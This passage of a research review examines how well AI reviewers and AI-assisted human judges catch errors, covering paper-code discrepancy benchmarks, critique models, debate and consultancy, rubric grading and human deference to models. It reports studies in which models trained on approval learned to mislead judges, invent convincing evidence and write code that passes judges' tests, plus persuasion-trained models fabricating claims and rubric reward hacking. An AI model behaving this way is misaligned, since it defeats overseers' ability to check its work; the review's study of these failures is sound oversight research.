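*SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) directly compares real and planted errors. It tested whether models could find places where a paper describes one method and its code does another. In one case, the code forced certain values to lie between 0 and 1, which the paper never mentioned. The 92 real discrepancies came from complaints on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and from reports by researchers who had tried to reproduce a paper. GPT-5 created 543 more by altering code.

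The best models found 46.7% of the real discrepancies, while GPT-5 found 70.0% of the planted ones. GPT-5 had an advantage on the planted ones because it had created them, but other models also found them easier. Across the top eight models, the published results average about 40% for real discrepancies and 53% for planted ones. Models' scores on the two sets were strongly correlated (0.94), so planted errors seem to be a good guide to which model is better, at least for this task, but using them overestimates how many real discrepancies a model will catch.

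Models again had the most trouble finding omissions, which here were important steps in the code that the paper left out. They also did worse on longer inputs, and most did worst on papers from 2025, which were largely missing from their training data. When the researchers supplied only the code, the top models still found about half as many real discrepancies as they had with the paper. The code often came with a summary of the paper, and some models may also have remembered the paper itself.

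### Flaws that are not on the list

SPOT counts every reported error that isn't on its list as a false alarm. Son and colleagues defend this on the grounds that their case studies made unlisted real errors look very unlikely. Baumgärtner and Gurevych found the opposite in their own data. They checked 224 unlisted discrepancies that three models had reported in 20 papers:

| Model | Unlisted reports that were real |
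|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.1% |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 67.0% |

SPOT's scoring method would have counted nearly all of these models' correct work as mistakes. Discrepancies between papers and code may be more common than errors serious enough for a retraction, so SPOT's 6.1% could still be roughly right, but that figure is best read as a minimum.

The researchers then added the confirmed discrepancies, except minor ones, to their list, bringing it to 129 for the 20 papers. Against this longer list, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 94.6% precision and 41.1% recall, and GPT-5 had 88.0% precision and 51.2% recall. This fits the prediction that AI reviewers have higher precision than recall. The recall figures are probably still too high, because the list lacks any discrepancies that neither people nor models noticed.

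### How many alarms are real

How far an editor can trust a tool's alarms depends on its false-alarm rate and on how common errors are, as well as on its recall. Suppose that 10 out of 100 papers contain a serious error, and that a tool flags 70% of the flawed papers and 10% of the sound ones. It flags 7 flawed papers and 9 sound ones, so only 7 of its 16 alarms, or 44%, are real. The 84 papers it doesn't flag include 3 with a serious error, so a paper that passes has a 3.6% chance of being flawed, down from 10% before the check.

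With recall *r*, false alarm rate *f* and a share *s* of flawed papers, the share of alarms that are real is

*rs* ÷ (*rs* + *f*(1 − *s*)).

Serious errors are probably less common in some fields than in others, and the same tool would raise a larger share of false alarms where errors are rarer. If only 2 papers in 100 were flawed, 12.5% of its alarms would be correct.

The false alarm rate in this formula is the share of *sound papers* that get an alarm, but most studies don't report that. Zubeldia and colleagues report the share of *criticisms* of unaltered papers that their panel judged clearly false, which was below 10% for most systems. Skepthical, for example, made 106 criticisms of the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, and the panel judged three of them false. If each of the three was about a different paper, 2.8% of criticisms were false but 20% of papers got a false alarm. Some kinds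 of criticism were also false much more often. Among the stronger systems' mathematical criticisms, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

Running a second tool finds more errors but brings more false alarms. If two tools have the same rates as in the example and make their mistakes independently, the results for the 100 papers are as follows:

| An alarm counts if it comes from | Flawed papers flagged | Sound papers flagged | Alarms that are real |
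|---|---|---|---|
| One tool used alone | 7.0 | 9.0 | 44% |
| Either of two tools | 9.1 | 17.1 | 35% |
| Both tools | 4.9 | 0.9 | 84% |

An author checking a draft might accept alarms from either tool, since a false alarm wastes only the time spent looking into it. An editor who wants to reject papers without further reading would need both tools to agree. Even then, the editor would reject about one sound paper for every five flawed ones and miss half of the serious errors.

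## Experiments in which people check with AI help

Tests with known errors measure what an AI reviewer reports, but not whether a reader believes the report. Other experiments measure the reader's verdict. The experimenters choose questions whose answers they know, then recruit people who can't reliably judge an answer alone because they lack the knowledge or the time. Some of them get AI help, such as a critique, a debate between two models or a conversation with one. The experimenters then score everyone's verdicts against the known answers.

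The result of these experiments depends heavily on what people with AI help are compared with. They can beat people without help just by copying a good model's answers. A harder test is whether they are more accurate than the model they are checking. If they aren't, accepting all of the model's answers would have worked at least as well.

### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find faults in short summaries of stories and articles. Some participants also saw up to eight criticisms by a model, which they could adopt with a click. Some summaries contained a flaw the writer had hidden on purpose. People found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it.

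This gain in recall came with almost no loss of precision. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 73% of the unaided criticisms valid and 71% of the aided ones, while the number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. But people with help still missed more than half of the hidden flaws, and most of the extra criticisms across the whole experiment were minor.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model can explain the flaws it detects. They had a model write two summaries and chose between them in two ways. In one, they kept the summary that the model estimated was less likely to contain a flaw. In the other, the model criticised each summary, people judged how serious the criticisms were, and the researchers kept the summary with the less serious criticisms. The estimates led to better choices, so the estimates contained information missing from the criticisms.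 This gap did not shrink as models got larger.

Part of the gap may come from the model recognising the style of writers whose summaries tend to be poor, rather than from flaws it left unexplained. The gap was also reversed on addition and reading-comprehension questions. Where it exists, it limits how much critiques can help. If an AI system gave the forty-school plan a low score but couldn't explain why, the researcher would have nothing to check.

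### CriticGPT

OpenAI later trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than other programmers from the same pool. Those programmers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. The researchers think CriticGPT caught more bugs mainly because the programmers wrote shorter reviews.

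CriticGPT also invented bugs more often than people did. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. To adjust this balance, the researchers generated 28 critiques of each program and picked the one with the highest total of predicted quality and a bonus for each passage it criticised. Raising the bonus produced longer critiques that caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones. The researchers did not know which size of bonus would help people most.

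When programmers edited CriticGPT's critiques, their reviews were more complete than those they wrote alone and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's. But the edited reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's, and the programmers kept or deleted its comments more often than they added their own. A researcher who edits an AI critique this way will remove some false criticisms but is unlikely to notice that it omits the two schools that dropped out.

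McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases that person lowered the rating substantially. Without critiques, second raters did so 6% of the time. Some of this difference comes from the critic selecting suspicious answers rather than from people judging better. There was also no answer key, so some critiques may have led people to mark down good answers.

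### Debate and consultancy

A critique gives the reader only one side, while a judge in a debate hears an advocate for each answer. Early debate experiments used multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories that the judges had not read. The advocates had read the stories and could show the judges quotations from them.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used people as the advocates. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after *consultancy*, in which a single advocate argues for one answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the advocates. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw neither the arguments nor the story the questions were about.

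Consultancy was easy to beat because the experimenters assigned the consultant to the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always trusted the consultant would score only 50%. Real AI systems usually argue for the answer they rate as most likely to be right, and a judge who trusts an accurate one will score well. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, call this more realistic arrangement open consultancy. They knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with open consultancy from a frontier model. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues had also found open consultancy hard to beat reliably.

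### Answer if you know, defer if you don't

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic had people answer difficult questions while talking with a language model. They did better than either the model alone or unaided people, and the researchers suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and offered a simpler explanation: people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

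This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, without anyone evaluating an argument. Suppose there are 100 questions with two possible answers each. A person knows the answers to 30 and guesses the rest, so she gets about 65 right alone. If the model is right 75% of the time on every kind of question, she gets 30 right herself and 52.5 of the other 70 by accepting its answers, for a total of 82.5.

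Now suppose the model improves, and then the questions get harder:

| | Person alone | Model alone | Together | Model's errors that she corrects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She knows 30 answers, model is 75% accurate | 65 | 75 | 82.5 | 7.5 of 25 |
| She knows 30 answers, model is 95% accurate | 65 | 95 | 96.5 | 1.5 of 5 |
| She knows 2 answers, model is 95% accurate | 51 | 95 | 95.1 | 0.1 of 5 |

If she knows a share *k* of the answers and the model's accuracy is *a*, their joint accuracy is

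*k* + (1 − *k*)*a*,

and she corrects a share *k* of the model's errors. On work that she couldn't have done herself, *k* is close to zero, so she corrects almost nothing. The joint score still looks excellent because the model is good. If the model made its errors only where she didn't know the answer, whether by chance or on purpose, she would correct none of them.

The reanalysis supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. On general-knowledge questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when people sent none. But harder questions could also have led to both longer conversations and more mistakes. In the other half of the experiment, people had five minutes to answer questions about a long story, and conversation length made no significant difference. People would rarely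 have known those answers in advance, so the strategy can't explain any gains there.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people answered questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who chatted with it were right 69% of the time, which was significantly worse. Those who also read a short argument for each answer reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model.

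The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each judged GPT-4's answers to 48 questions from the same fields, spending about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half of the freelancers also received questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. Those with this guidance reached 73% accuracy and those without it reached 74%, while accepting every answer would have given 75%. Experts looked at the guidance for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, and thought only 39% of it was likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

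### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

People in the second experiment grew more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Many who found no evidence against an answer took that as support for it. One participant who accepted a wrong answer to a law question wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

Finding nothing wrong with an answer justifies slightly more confidence in it. Suppose that 75 of 100 answers are right, and that research exposes 5 of the 25 wrong ones. Of the 95 that survive, 75 are right, so confidence in each should rise from 75% to 79%. Confidence in the 5 exposed answers should fall to zero, which lowers the average for all 25 wrong answers to 63%. People who weigh evidence correctly will therefore become less sure of wrong answers on average, although they may become surer of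 some. The freelancers became surer on average, which suggests that they gave too much weight to evidence that supported the model's answers. Another possibility is that the online evidence about those questions happened to be misleading, since the set had only 12 wrong answers.

Participants' confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so their research had some use, but it did not reverse their first impression often enough for them to beat the model.

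*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and *automation bias* is the tendency to assume that a machine is right. Similar results are common outside AI safety. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Recchia and colleagues note that the losses in that review came in tasks that required a decision, while teams gained in tasks that involved creating something. They also note that teams did better than either partner alone when people were better at the task than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when people weren't. People overseeing a system that knows more than they do would be in the second situation.

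### Training a model on human approval

These experiments did not change the model. If developers reward a model for approval, as many do through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it may learn to produce work that only looks right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards meant to imitate human judgments. People then judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten minutes for each program.

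Approval rose in all three versions of the experiment, but correctness hardly changed:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward based on general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
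| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first version, judges ended up doing worse than chance. Their effort had not dropped, since they used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs after training than before.

The trained models wrote more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. They also wrote programs that were harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests. One faulty program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its mistake was easier to see.

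### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with this experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, first posted in December 2025, they report that the training software cut the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), to fewer than 500 each. They estimate that the model could not have worked out the right answer in 86 to 88% of cases. The reward model, which scored the model's answers during training, was not given the passage at all. Under these conditions, a model can earn more reward by sounding convincing but has little opportunity to do so by being right.

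They repeated one of the three versions with a newer model, gave both the answering model and the reward model the full passage, and let the answering model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages and hid them from the reward model, as in the original experiment, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. Access to the full passage therefore accounts for much of the gain.

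Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with human judges or retrain models for the other two versions. They accept that rewarding approval gives a model some incentive to mislead, but doubt that the original experiment shows how strong this effect is in ordinary training. The original researchers reply that the missing information was part of the design, because real evaluators often can't check a long source either.

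The experiment still shows that a model can learn to fool human judges, because the people in it did accept more wrong answers, but it doesn't show that this is the usual result of RLHF. For research critiques, the important condition is whether the person giving the reward can see the relevant evidence. A reader who rates a critique without opening the data is in much the same position as the reward model that was never given the passage. However, the AI reviewer would normally have the whole paper, so it could earn approval by being right, which the model in the original experiment could rarely do.

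Other work also finds that answers can win approval without being true. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to over 80% and also made misleading language more common. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), models were rewarded only for changing a receiver's beliefs, and in one test with a stubborn receiver, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. Neither figure measures how many false claims would get past a careful expert. One possible remedy is to collect ratings later. *RLHS* (2025) compared ordinary RLHF with training on feedback that takes simulated consequences into account. Ordinary RLHF produced higher satisfaction at first, but it received lower ratings in hindsight and benefited users less.

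### Four reviewers who read the same critique

AI help could also make reviewers' opinions less independent. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) includes a small study of one paper that the ICLR conference had rejected. Wang and colleagues gave four researchers the same ChatGPT critique and asked each to rate the paper. The new ratings were 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. On ICLR's scale, 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it.

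The critique may have moved everyone's ratings towards the middle, as Wang and colleagues suggest. It listed many strengths and weaknesses, and only two of the four researchers consulted the paper itself. When asked to rate the paper based on the same critique, ChatGPT gave it an 8.

But the narrow range could have other explanations. The researchers chose this paper partly because its original reviewers disagreed so much, so a new group would probably have disagreed less anyway. Chance could also explain it. Two of the four original ratings were next to the threshold, and if each new reviewer had a 50% chance of giving such a rating without any critique, all four would do so one time in 16. The study also had no comparison group of new reviewers who rated the paper without the critique.

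Even a real effect would not necessarily be harmful, because good information should make people agree more. It would be harmful if they also shared the critique's mistakes. The design effect, used earlier for pupils at the same school, is 2.5 for four reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. Their average is therefore only as informative as that of 4 ÷ 2.5 = 1.6 independent reviewers.

Nobody can estimate the correlation between reviewers' errors from one paper, because it depends on whether the same reviewers tend to be wrong together across many papers. Four people are enough to show the arrangement is workable, and all four found it easier than an ordinary review. Three thought it improved their work, but the fourth thought it made their work worse and worried that the critique might be biased.

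### From questions with answers to research

Research critiques differ from these tasks in ways that could make AI help more or less useful. The researcher with the reading-app study knows her field and her data, while most of the participants were laypeople judging law or surgery. Recchia and colleagues say the bias they found may be weaker among experts. The researcher can also run a new analysis, which is better evidence than anything the freelancers could find online in 20 minutes.

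However, the participants knew that exactly one of two answers was right, and they usually had to judge a single claim. The researcher doesn't know how many flaws her study has, and some may be omissions. Judges in the debate experiments could rely on quotations from a story that contained the answer, but no passage in her draft settles whether printed books are the right comparison. McAleese and colleagues similarly caution that the programs they tested were short, while real bugs can be spread over many lines.

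The finding that specific criticisms help people notice flaws is the most likely to carry over to research, because there too a criticism gives people something to check. It fits the prediction that AI help works best when it points to a particular error. There is weaker support for the other half of that prediction, that help does much less for recognising sound work. The freelancers' experience fits it, but the experiments on summaries and code mostly measured whether people found flaws, not whether they correctly approved sound work.

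Defenders of AI assistance reply that these experiments used models far weaker than current ones. Recchia and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to supply the help, and current systems find many errors that those models would have missed. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own work, even though that work was harder to criticise. McAleese and colleagues expect AI critics to keep improving while human intelligence does not, which they see as a reason to develop such help. The disappointing results also come from simple methods, and Recchia and colleagues say that little can be concluded from their results about the prospects of more elaborate ones, such as debates with several rounds.

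This is a good reason not to treat 45% or 74% as a limit on what people can achieve with AI help. But as models improve, deferring to them also becomes more tempting, and people who defer will score higher without getting better at checking. To show that people are overseeing the model, an experiment would have to report how many of the model's errors they catch on questions they could not have answered themselves.

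## Experiment plans graded by rubric

Carrying out an experiment plan may take months, so researchers who want to score many AI-written plans often use a rubric instead. The rubric replaces the broad question of whether a plan is good with narrow criteria, such as whether it includes a control group. A language model checks the plan against each criterion, and the plan's score is the share it meets.

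### Where the criteria come from

Experts can't write thousands of rubrics, so recent projects use models to derive them from published papers. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, had a model read a paper and write the research goal, fifteen features that any valid plan would need, and a summary of the paper's own solution. Another model kept the best ten. The AI system under test sees only the goal, while the grader also sees the features and the summary, which makes marking a plan easier than writing one.

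Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025), in *Idea2Plan*, used a similar method on 200 machine-learning papers and worded the criteria as yes/no questions. One of the papers is about jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to bypass its safeguards. It tests whether the answers that a model gives after a jailbreak are any use. Here are four of the criteria, reworded, with the verdicts on a plan by GPT-5:

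| Criterion | What the plan contained | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Does the plan note that existing tests neglect how capable the model still is after an attack? | A remark that the resulting answers may not be useful or accurate | Yes |
| Does it define a measure of usefulness after a successful attack? | Accuracy on the questions that the model did not refuse | Yes |
| Does it examine whether the loss depends on how hard the task is? | An optional test of whether attacks do more harm to multi-step reasoning | No |
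| Does it cite work on attacks in which a model keeps rewriting the prompt? | Citations of other kinds of attack | No |

On these four criteria alone, the plan would score 50%. The third verdict is debatable, since problems with more steps are usually harder. The fourth is easy to check but is weak evidence of whether the experiment would work.

Goel and colleagues' grader looks for each feature in the plan and also checks the relevant part against seven general guidelines, which cover problems such as vagueness, needless cost and overlooked flaws. The plan gets credit for a feature only if the grader finds that this part violates none of the guidelines.

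Experts mostly approved of the criteria. In Goel and colleagues' study, experts rated 84% of the features as at least necessary for a good plan, but this doesn't show whether the lists left anything out. Huang and colleagues asked about coverage, and their experts gave every section of the rubrics an average of at least 4 out of 5. However, only eight experts took part, and each assessed the rubric for a single paper.

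### Agreement depends on the criterion

Goel and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 grade the same plans. The table gives the range of agreement across pairs of judges and three collections of papers:

| What the judges decided about part of a plan | Kappa | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| It handles everything in the criterion | 0.57–0.63 | 80–84% |
| It is detailed and specific | 0.33–0.45 | 69–79% |
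| It has no overlooked flaws | 0.20–0.34 | 58–70% |
| Its rationale is well justified | 0.20–0.35 | 63–73% |
| It is consistent with the rest of the plan | 0.23–0.29 | 79–89% |
| It is efficient in cost and effort | 0.17–0.25 | 67–87% |
| It raises no ethical issues | 0.18–0.25 | 90–95% |

The judges agreed most on whether the plan contained what the criterion required, which they could check by finding a passage in the plan. No single passage can show that a plan has no overlooked flaws, and different judges may think of different flaws. Kappa is low for ethics mainly because nearly every plan passes. That doesn't explain the low kappas for overlooked flaws and rationale, where raw agreement is also poor.

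People also agree well about what a plan contains. Huang and colleagues had two people independently grade 30 plans, and they gave the same answer to 88.4% of the questions, with a kappa of 0.768, far above the 0.28 that Kim and colleagues found when experts judged whether criticisms were correct. But the graders were deciding things like whether a plan defined a measure of success, which is easier than deciding whether the measure was good.

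Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?*, used a rubric with six parts, each scored from 0 to 5 by comparison with the design in a published paper. They measured agreement between GPT-5.2 and a human expert on 60 plans with a weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement of three points nine times as heavily as a disagreement of one:

| Part of the plan | Weighted kappa |
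|---|---|
| Ablation studies, which remove one component of a method to see whether it matters | 0.80 |
| Supplementary analyses | 0.79 |
| Main experiment | 0.76 |
| Measures of performance | 0.75 |
| Datasets | 0.74 |
| Baselines, the existing methods used for comparison | 0.73 |

This order is plausible. A grader can see which components a plan tests because the description of the method lists them, but the grader has to judge whether an unfamiliar dataset would be as suitable as the paper's. The differences could also be chance, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.66 to 0.89 for ablations and 0.55 to 0.87 for baselines).

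As predicted, rubrics seem to make graders more consistent than overall opinions do. Goel and colleagues' judges agreed with a kappa of 0.37 to 0.42 on whether a plan fully satisfied a criterion. When they chose the better of two plans from the main experiment, kappa was only 0.04 to 0.23. Kappa was lower partly because one model's plans won most of the comparisons, but raw agreement was usually lower too.

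### The same plan can score 25% or 84%

To compare the judges with people, Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning experts, who spent 225 hours assessing plans for 100 research goals. For each goal, three experts compared a plan by Qwen-3-30B, a small open model, with a plan by the same model after training on rubric scores. GPT-5 chose the same plan as most of the experts 75% of the time (kappa 0.44), Gemini 74% (0.27) and Claude 50% (0.08). A majority vote of the three models matched the experts 69% of the time, less often than GPT-5 alone.

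The judges were much stricter than the experts about single criteria. GPT-5 passed only 29.3% of the criteria that most experts thought the trained model's plans had met, and it failed 95.0% of those that the experts had failed. It agreed with the experts on 39.7% overall. If the experts passed a share *h* of the criteria, then

0.293*h* + 0.950(1 − *h*) = 0.397,

so *h* is about 0.84. GPT-5 itself passed only about 25%. When it failed a criterion, the experts had passed it about 80% of the time.

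Much of this gap comes from a difference in standards. The experts tended to pass a criterion if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly, while the models had to fail it for any one of seven faults. Huang and colleagues found the opposite problem with their simpler yes/no questions, which all five models they tested graded too leniently. People disagreed with about 14% of the "yes" verdicts from o4-mini, the judge used for their main results. A rubric score is therefore hard to interpret by itself and is more useful for comparing plans that the same judge has graded under the same instructions.

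### Ranking models is easier than judging one plan

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) tested AI agents on a chemistry problem with a known answer. Each agent had to work out which of 20 mechanisms was driving a simulated reaction. It could run up to five experiments, choosing the starting concentrations for each after seeing how well every mechanism fitted the earlier results.

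GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 then graded the agents' written reasoning. Among other things, they scored whether each proposed experiment targeted a difference between the remaining mechanisms, and whether the agent predicted what each mechanism would produce. Two researchers with chemistry expertise scored 60 of the same pieces of reasoning, six from each of ten models. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that two graders put everything in the same order and 0 means that their orders are unrelated:

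| Graders compared | Ranking the ten models | Scoring single pieces of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictions:** expert 1 and the AI judges | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| **Predictions:** expert 2 and the AI judges | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| **Predictions:** the two experts | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| **Experiment design:** expert 1 and the AI judges | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| **Experiment design:** expert 2 and the AI judges | 0.82 | 0.54 |
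| **Experiment design:** the two experts | 0.60 | 0.73 |

The AI judges agreed with the experts more closely when ranking models than when judging single pieces of reasoning. They also agreed more closely on predictions than on experiment design, where the evidence is weaker. With only ten models to rank, the confidence interval for the 0.58 runs from −0.12 to 0.88.

Rankings of models are more reliable because errors average out over many plans. Suppose one model's plans deserve 0.3 points more than another's on average, and scores for single plans have a standard deviation of 0.5 around each model's average. Comparing one plan from each model identifies the better model about 66% of the time. Averaging six plans from each raises this to 85%, and averaging 120 makes a mistake very unlikely. As with the expert ratings of criticisms, a consistent bias, such as favoring long plans, would not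 average out.

The human experts in Goel and colleagues' study show the same contrast. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons. If each expert independently had a 70% chance of preferring it, whatever the goal, all three would agree on about 37 of the 100 goals (0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37) and favour the trained model on 34 of them. They actually agreed on 33 and favoured the trained model on 31. The study is good evidence that training improved the plans on average, but these figures are no evidence that experts could agree on which particular plans were better. Tied scores may have hidden some agreement.

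Results like these could help the researcher with the reading-app study choose an AI system, but they would help her much less in deciding whether to run the forty-school trial, because she has only one plan to judge.

### Good plans that differ from the paper

A rubric based on one paper can penalise a sound plan for making different choices. Under Liu and colleagues' rubric, a plan that uses none of the paper's key datasets normally gets at most 1 out of 5 for datasets, even if its alternatives suit the task. It can score higher if the judge considers its datasets better than the paper's.

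One of their main findings is that models are worse at choosing datasets, baselines and measures than at deciding which kinds of experiment to run, with average scores 2.78 points apart on two 15-point scales. But the judge ignores the plan's datasets and baselines when it grades the kinds of experiment, and deducts points for a mismatch only on the other scale. Some of the gap could therefore come from how the rubric works rather than from a weakness in the models.

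Huang and colleagues try to avoid the problem through wording. Their instructions replace a question about a jailbreak that uses "legitimate QA pairs" with one about any jailbreak based on fine-tuning, and they mention datasets only as examples. Broader criteria are fairer but easier to meet. If a criterion for the reading trial required equal time with printed books, a plan that used ordinary lessons as the comparison would fail. A criterion that required "a suitable comparison group" would allow either comparison, but it would leave the grader with the original difficulty of deciding what is suitable.

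A rubric can also repeat a paper's omissions. If a published reading trial had no rule for schools that drop out, a rubric based on it would probably lack one too, and the researcher's plan could get full marks without such a rule. On a newer set of papers from 2026, GPT-5.5 with a coding agent and a literature search tool met 91.8% of Huang and colleagues' criteria for methods and 80.5% of those for experiments. It can evidently produce most of the main elements of a good paper's design, but these scores don't rule out flaws that the rubrics miss.

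The alternative is to use the same criteria for every proposal. *AlphaIdeaBench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores proposals on 12 general criteria, including whether the work fits a stated budget, without comparing them with a published solution. This removes the penalty for originality, but the grader no longer has a list of what each problem requires.

Zhou and colleagues checked only their four criteria for novelty against human opinion, using reviewers' comments on 600 papers. On 94 to 97% of papers, the judge's scores for the novelty of the problem and the method were within one point of the scores derived from those comments. This is a weak test, because the average score was about 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and a judge that always answered 3 would be within one point of every score from 2 to 4. Exact matches ranged from 43 to 58%. Zhou and colleagues did not check the criteria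 for validity and feasibility against human opinion, though these matter more for an experiment plan.

### Adjusting a rubric until judge and human agree

Liu and colleagues compared the AI judge's scores with the expert's, revised the rubric and the prompt where the two differed, and repeated this until agreement was high enough. Their final agreement figures therefore partly measure how well the rubric fits one expert's opinions of those 60 plans. An independent test would keep the rubric fixed and use new plans.

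It would also need another expert. Liu and colleagues conclude that the judge is about as reliable as a second human rater, but they had no second rater to compare it with. Kuroki and colleagues used two experts and set in advance a target correlation of 0.70 for ranking models. They reported that the correlation for experiment design reached the target with only one of the experts.

### Training a model on its rubric score

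Goel and colleagues built their rubrics mainly to train models. Experts gave the trained model's plans an average of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 before training, but the plans did not improve in every way:

| Question | Comparisons won by the trained model |
|---|---|
| Which plan better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which is sounder? | 72.5% |
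| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with less needless complexity? | 36.4% |

During training, a copy of the untrained model graded the plans. Its scores for efficiency in cost and effort rose, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell. After about 120 training steps, the grader's overall scores kept rising, but Claude's no longer rose as much. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the grader's scores. The researchers had limited plans to 750 words because longer plans tend to meet more criteria. They used the version of the model from step 100, and could choose when to stop because a stronger model was available to check the scores. Developers of the strongest models would need human experts to do this.

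The human comparison covered only machine learning. For medical papers and for recent preprints in other sciences, rubric scores also rose, but Claude preferred the trained model's plans in only 29% of direct comparisons, while GPT-5 and Gemini preferred them in most.

Research on medical answers has found larger conflicts between rubric scores and overall quality. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training for clinical consultations raised coverage of rubric items by five percentage points, while appropriateness fell by 28. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some aspects of quality got worse as total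 scores rose. The conflict may be smaller for research plans, since Goel and colleagues' experts preferred the trained model overall.

Using a stronger judge only partly solves the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) counts the criteria that the training judge passes and a stronger judge rejects. This count shows when a model is exploiting a weak judge, but it misses any fault the rubric doesn't cover, because both judges use the same rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to fix defects in the rubric before training starts.

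In Kuroki and colleagues' chemistry problem, models with higher scores for experiment design identified the right mechanism more often (rank correlation 0.92). This counts against the prediction that rubric grades are a poor guide to whether plans work, at least for comparing how well models plan. But instructions alone can also raise a score. When the researchers told nine models to follow the steps in the rubric, all nine got higher average scores for their predictions, and none became measurably better at finding the mechanism. The judges saw the reasoning but not how informative each experiment turned out to be, so an agent could get full marks for clear predictions about an experiment that gave it very little information.

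## Proposals and arguments judged against expert preference

Some outputs can't be compared with a result, a known error or a published paper. A laboratory choosing between two research proposals usually can't carry out both to see which was better, and no experiment will show whether a philosophical argument is good. Such outputs can only be judged against what experts prefer. A model that agrees with an expert 60% of the time is doing badly if two experts would agree with each other 95% of the time, but well if they would agree only 60% of the time. Judging a model this way therefore starts with measuring how often experts agree.

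### Two committees and the same papers

NeurIPS, the conference that Leike used as an example of reliable evaluation, tested the consistency of its reviewing in 2014 and 2021. The organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two committees that worked separately. Both times, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

This is compatible with the 77% agreement that Leike cites. If the committees agree on 77 of every 100 papers, they split on 23. If each committee accepts 23 papers, those disagreements divide evenly, so each accepts 11 or 12 papers that the other rejects, which is about half of its list. Most of the 77% comes from the 65 or so papers that both committees reject. The committees still did better than chance, since two committees that each accepted 23 papers at random would, on average, each reject 77% of the papers the other accepted.

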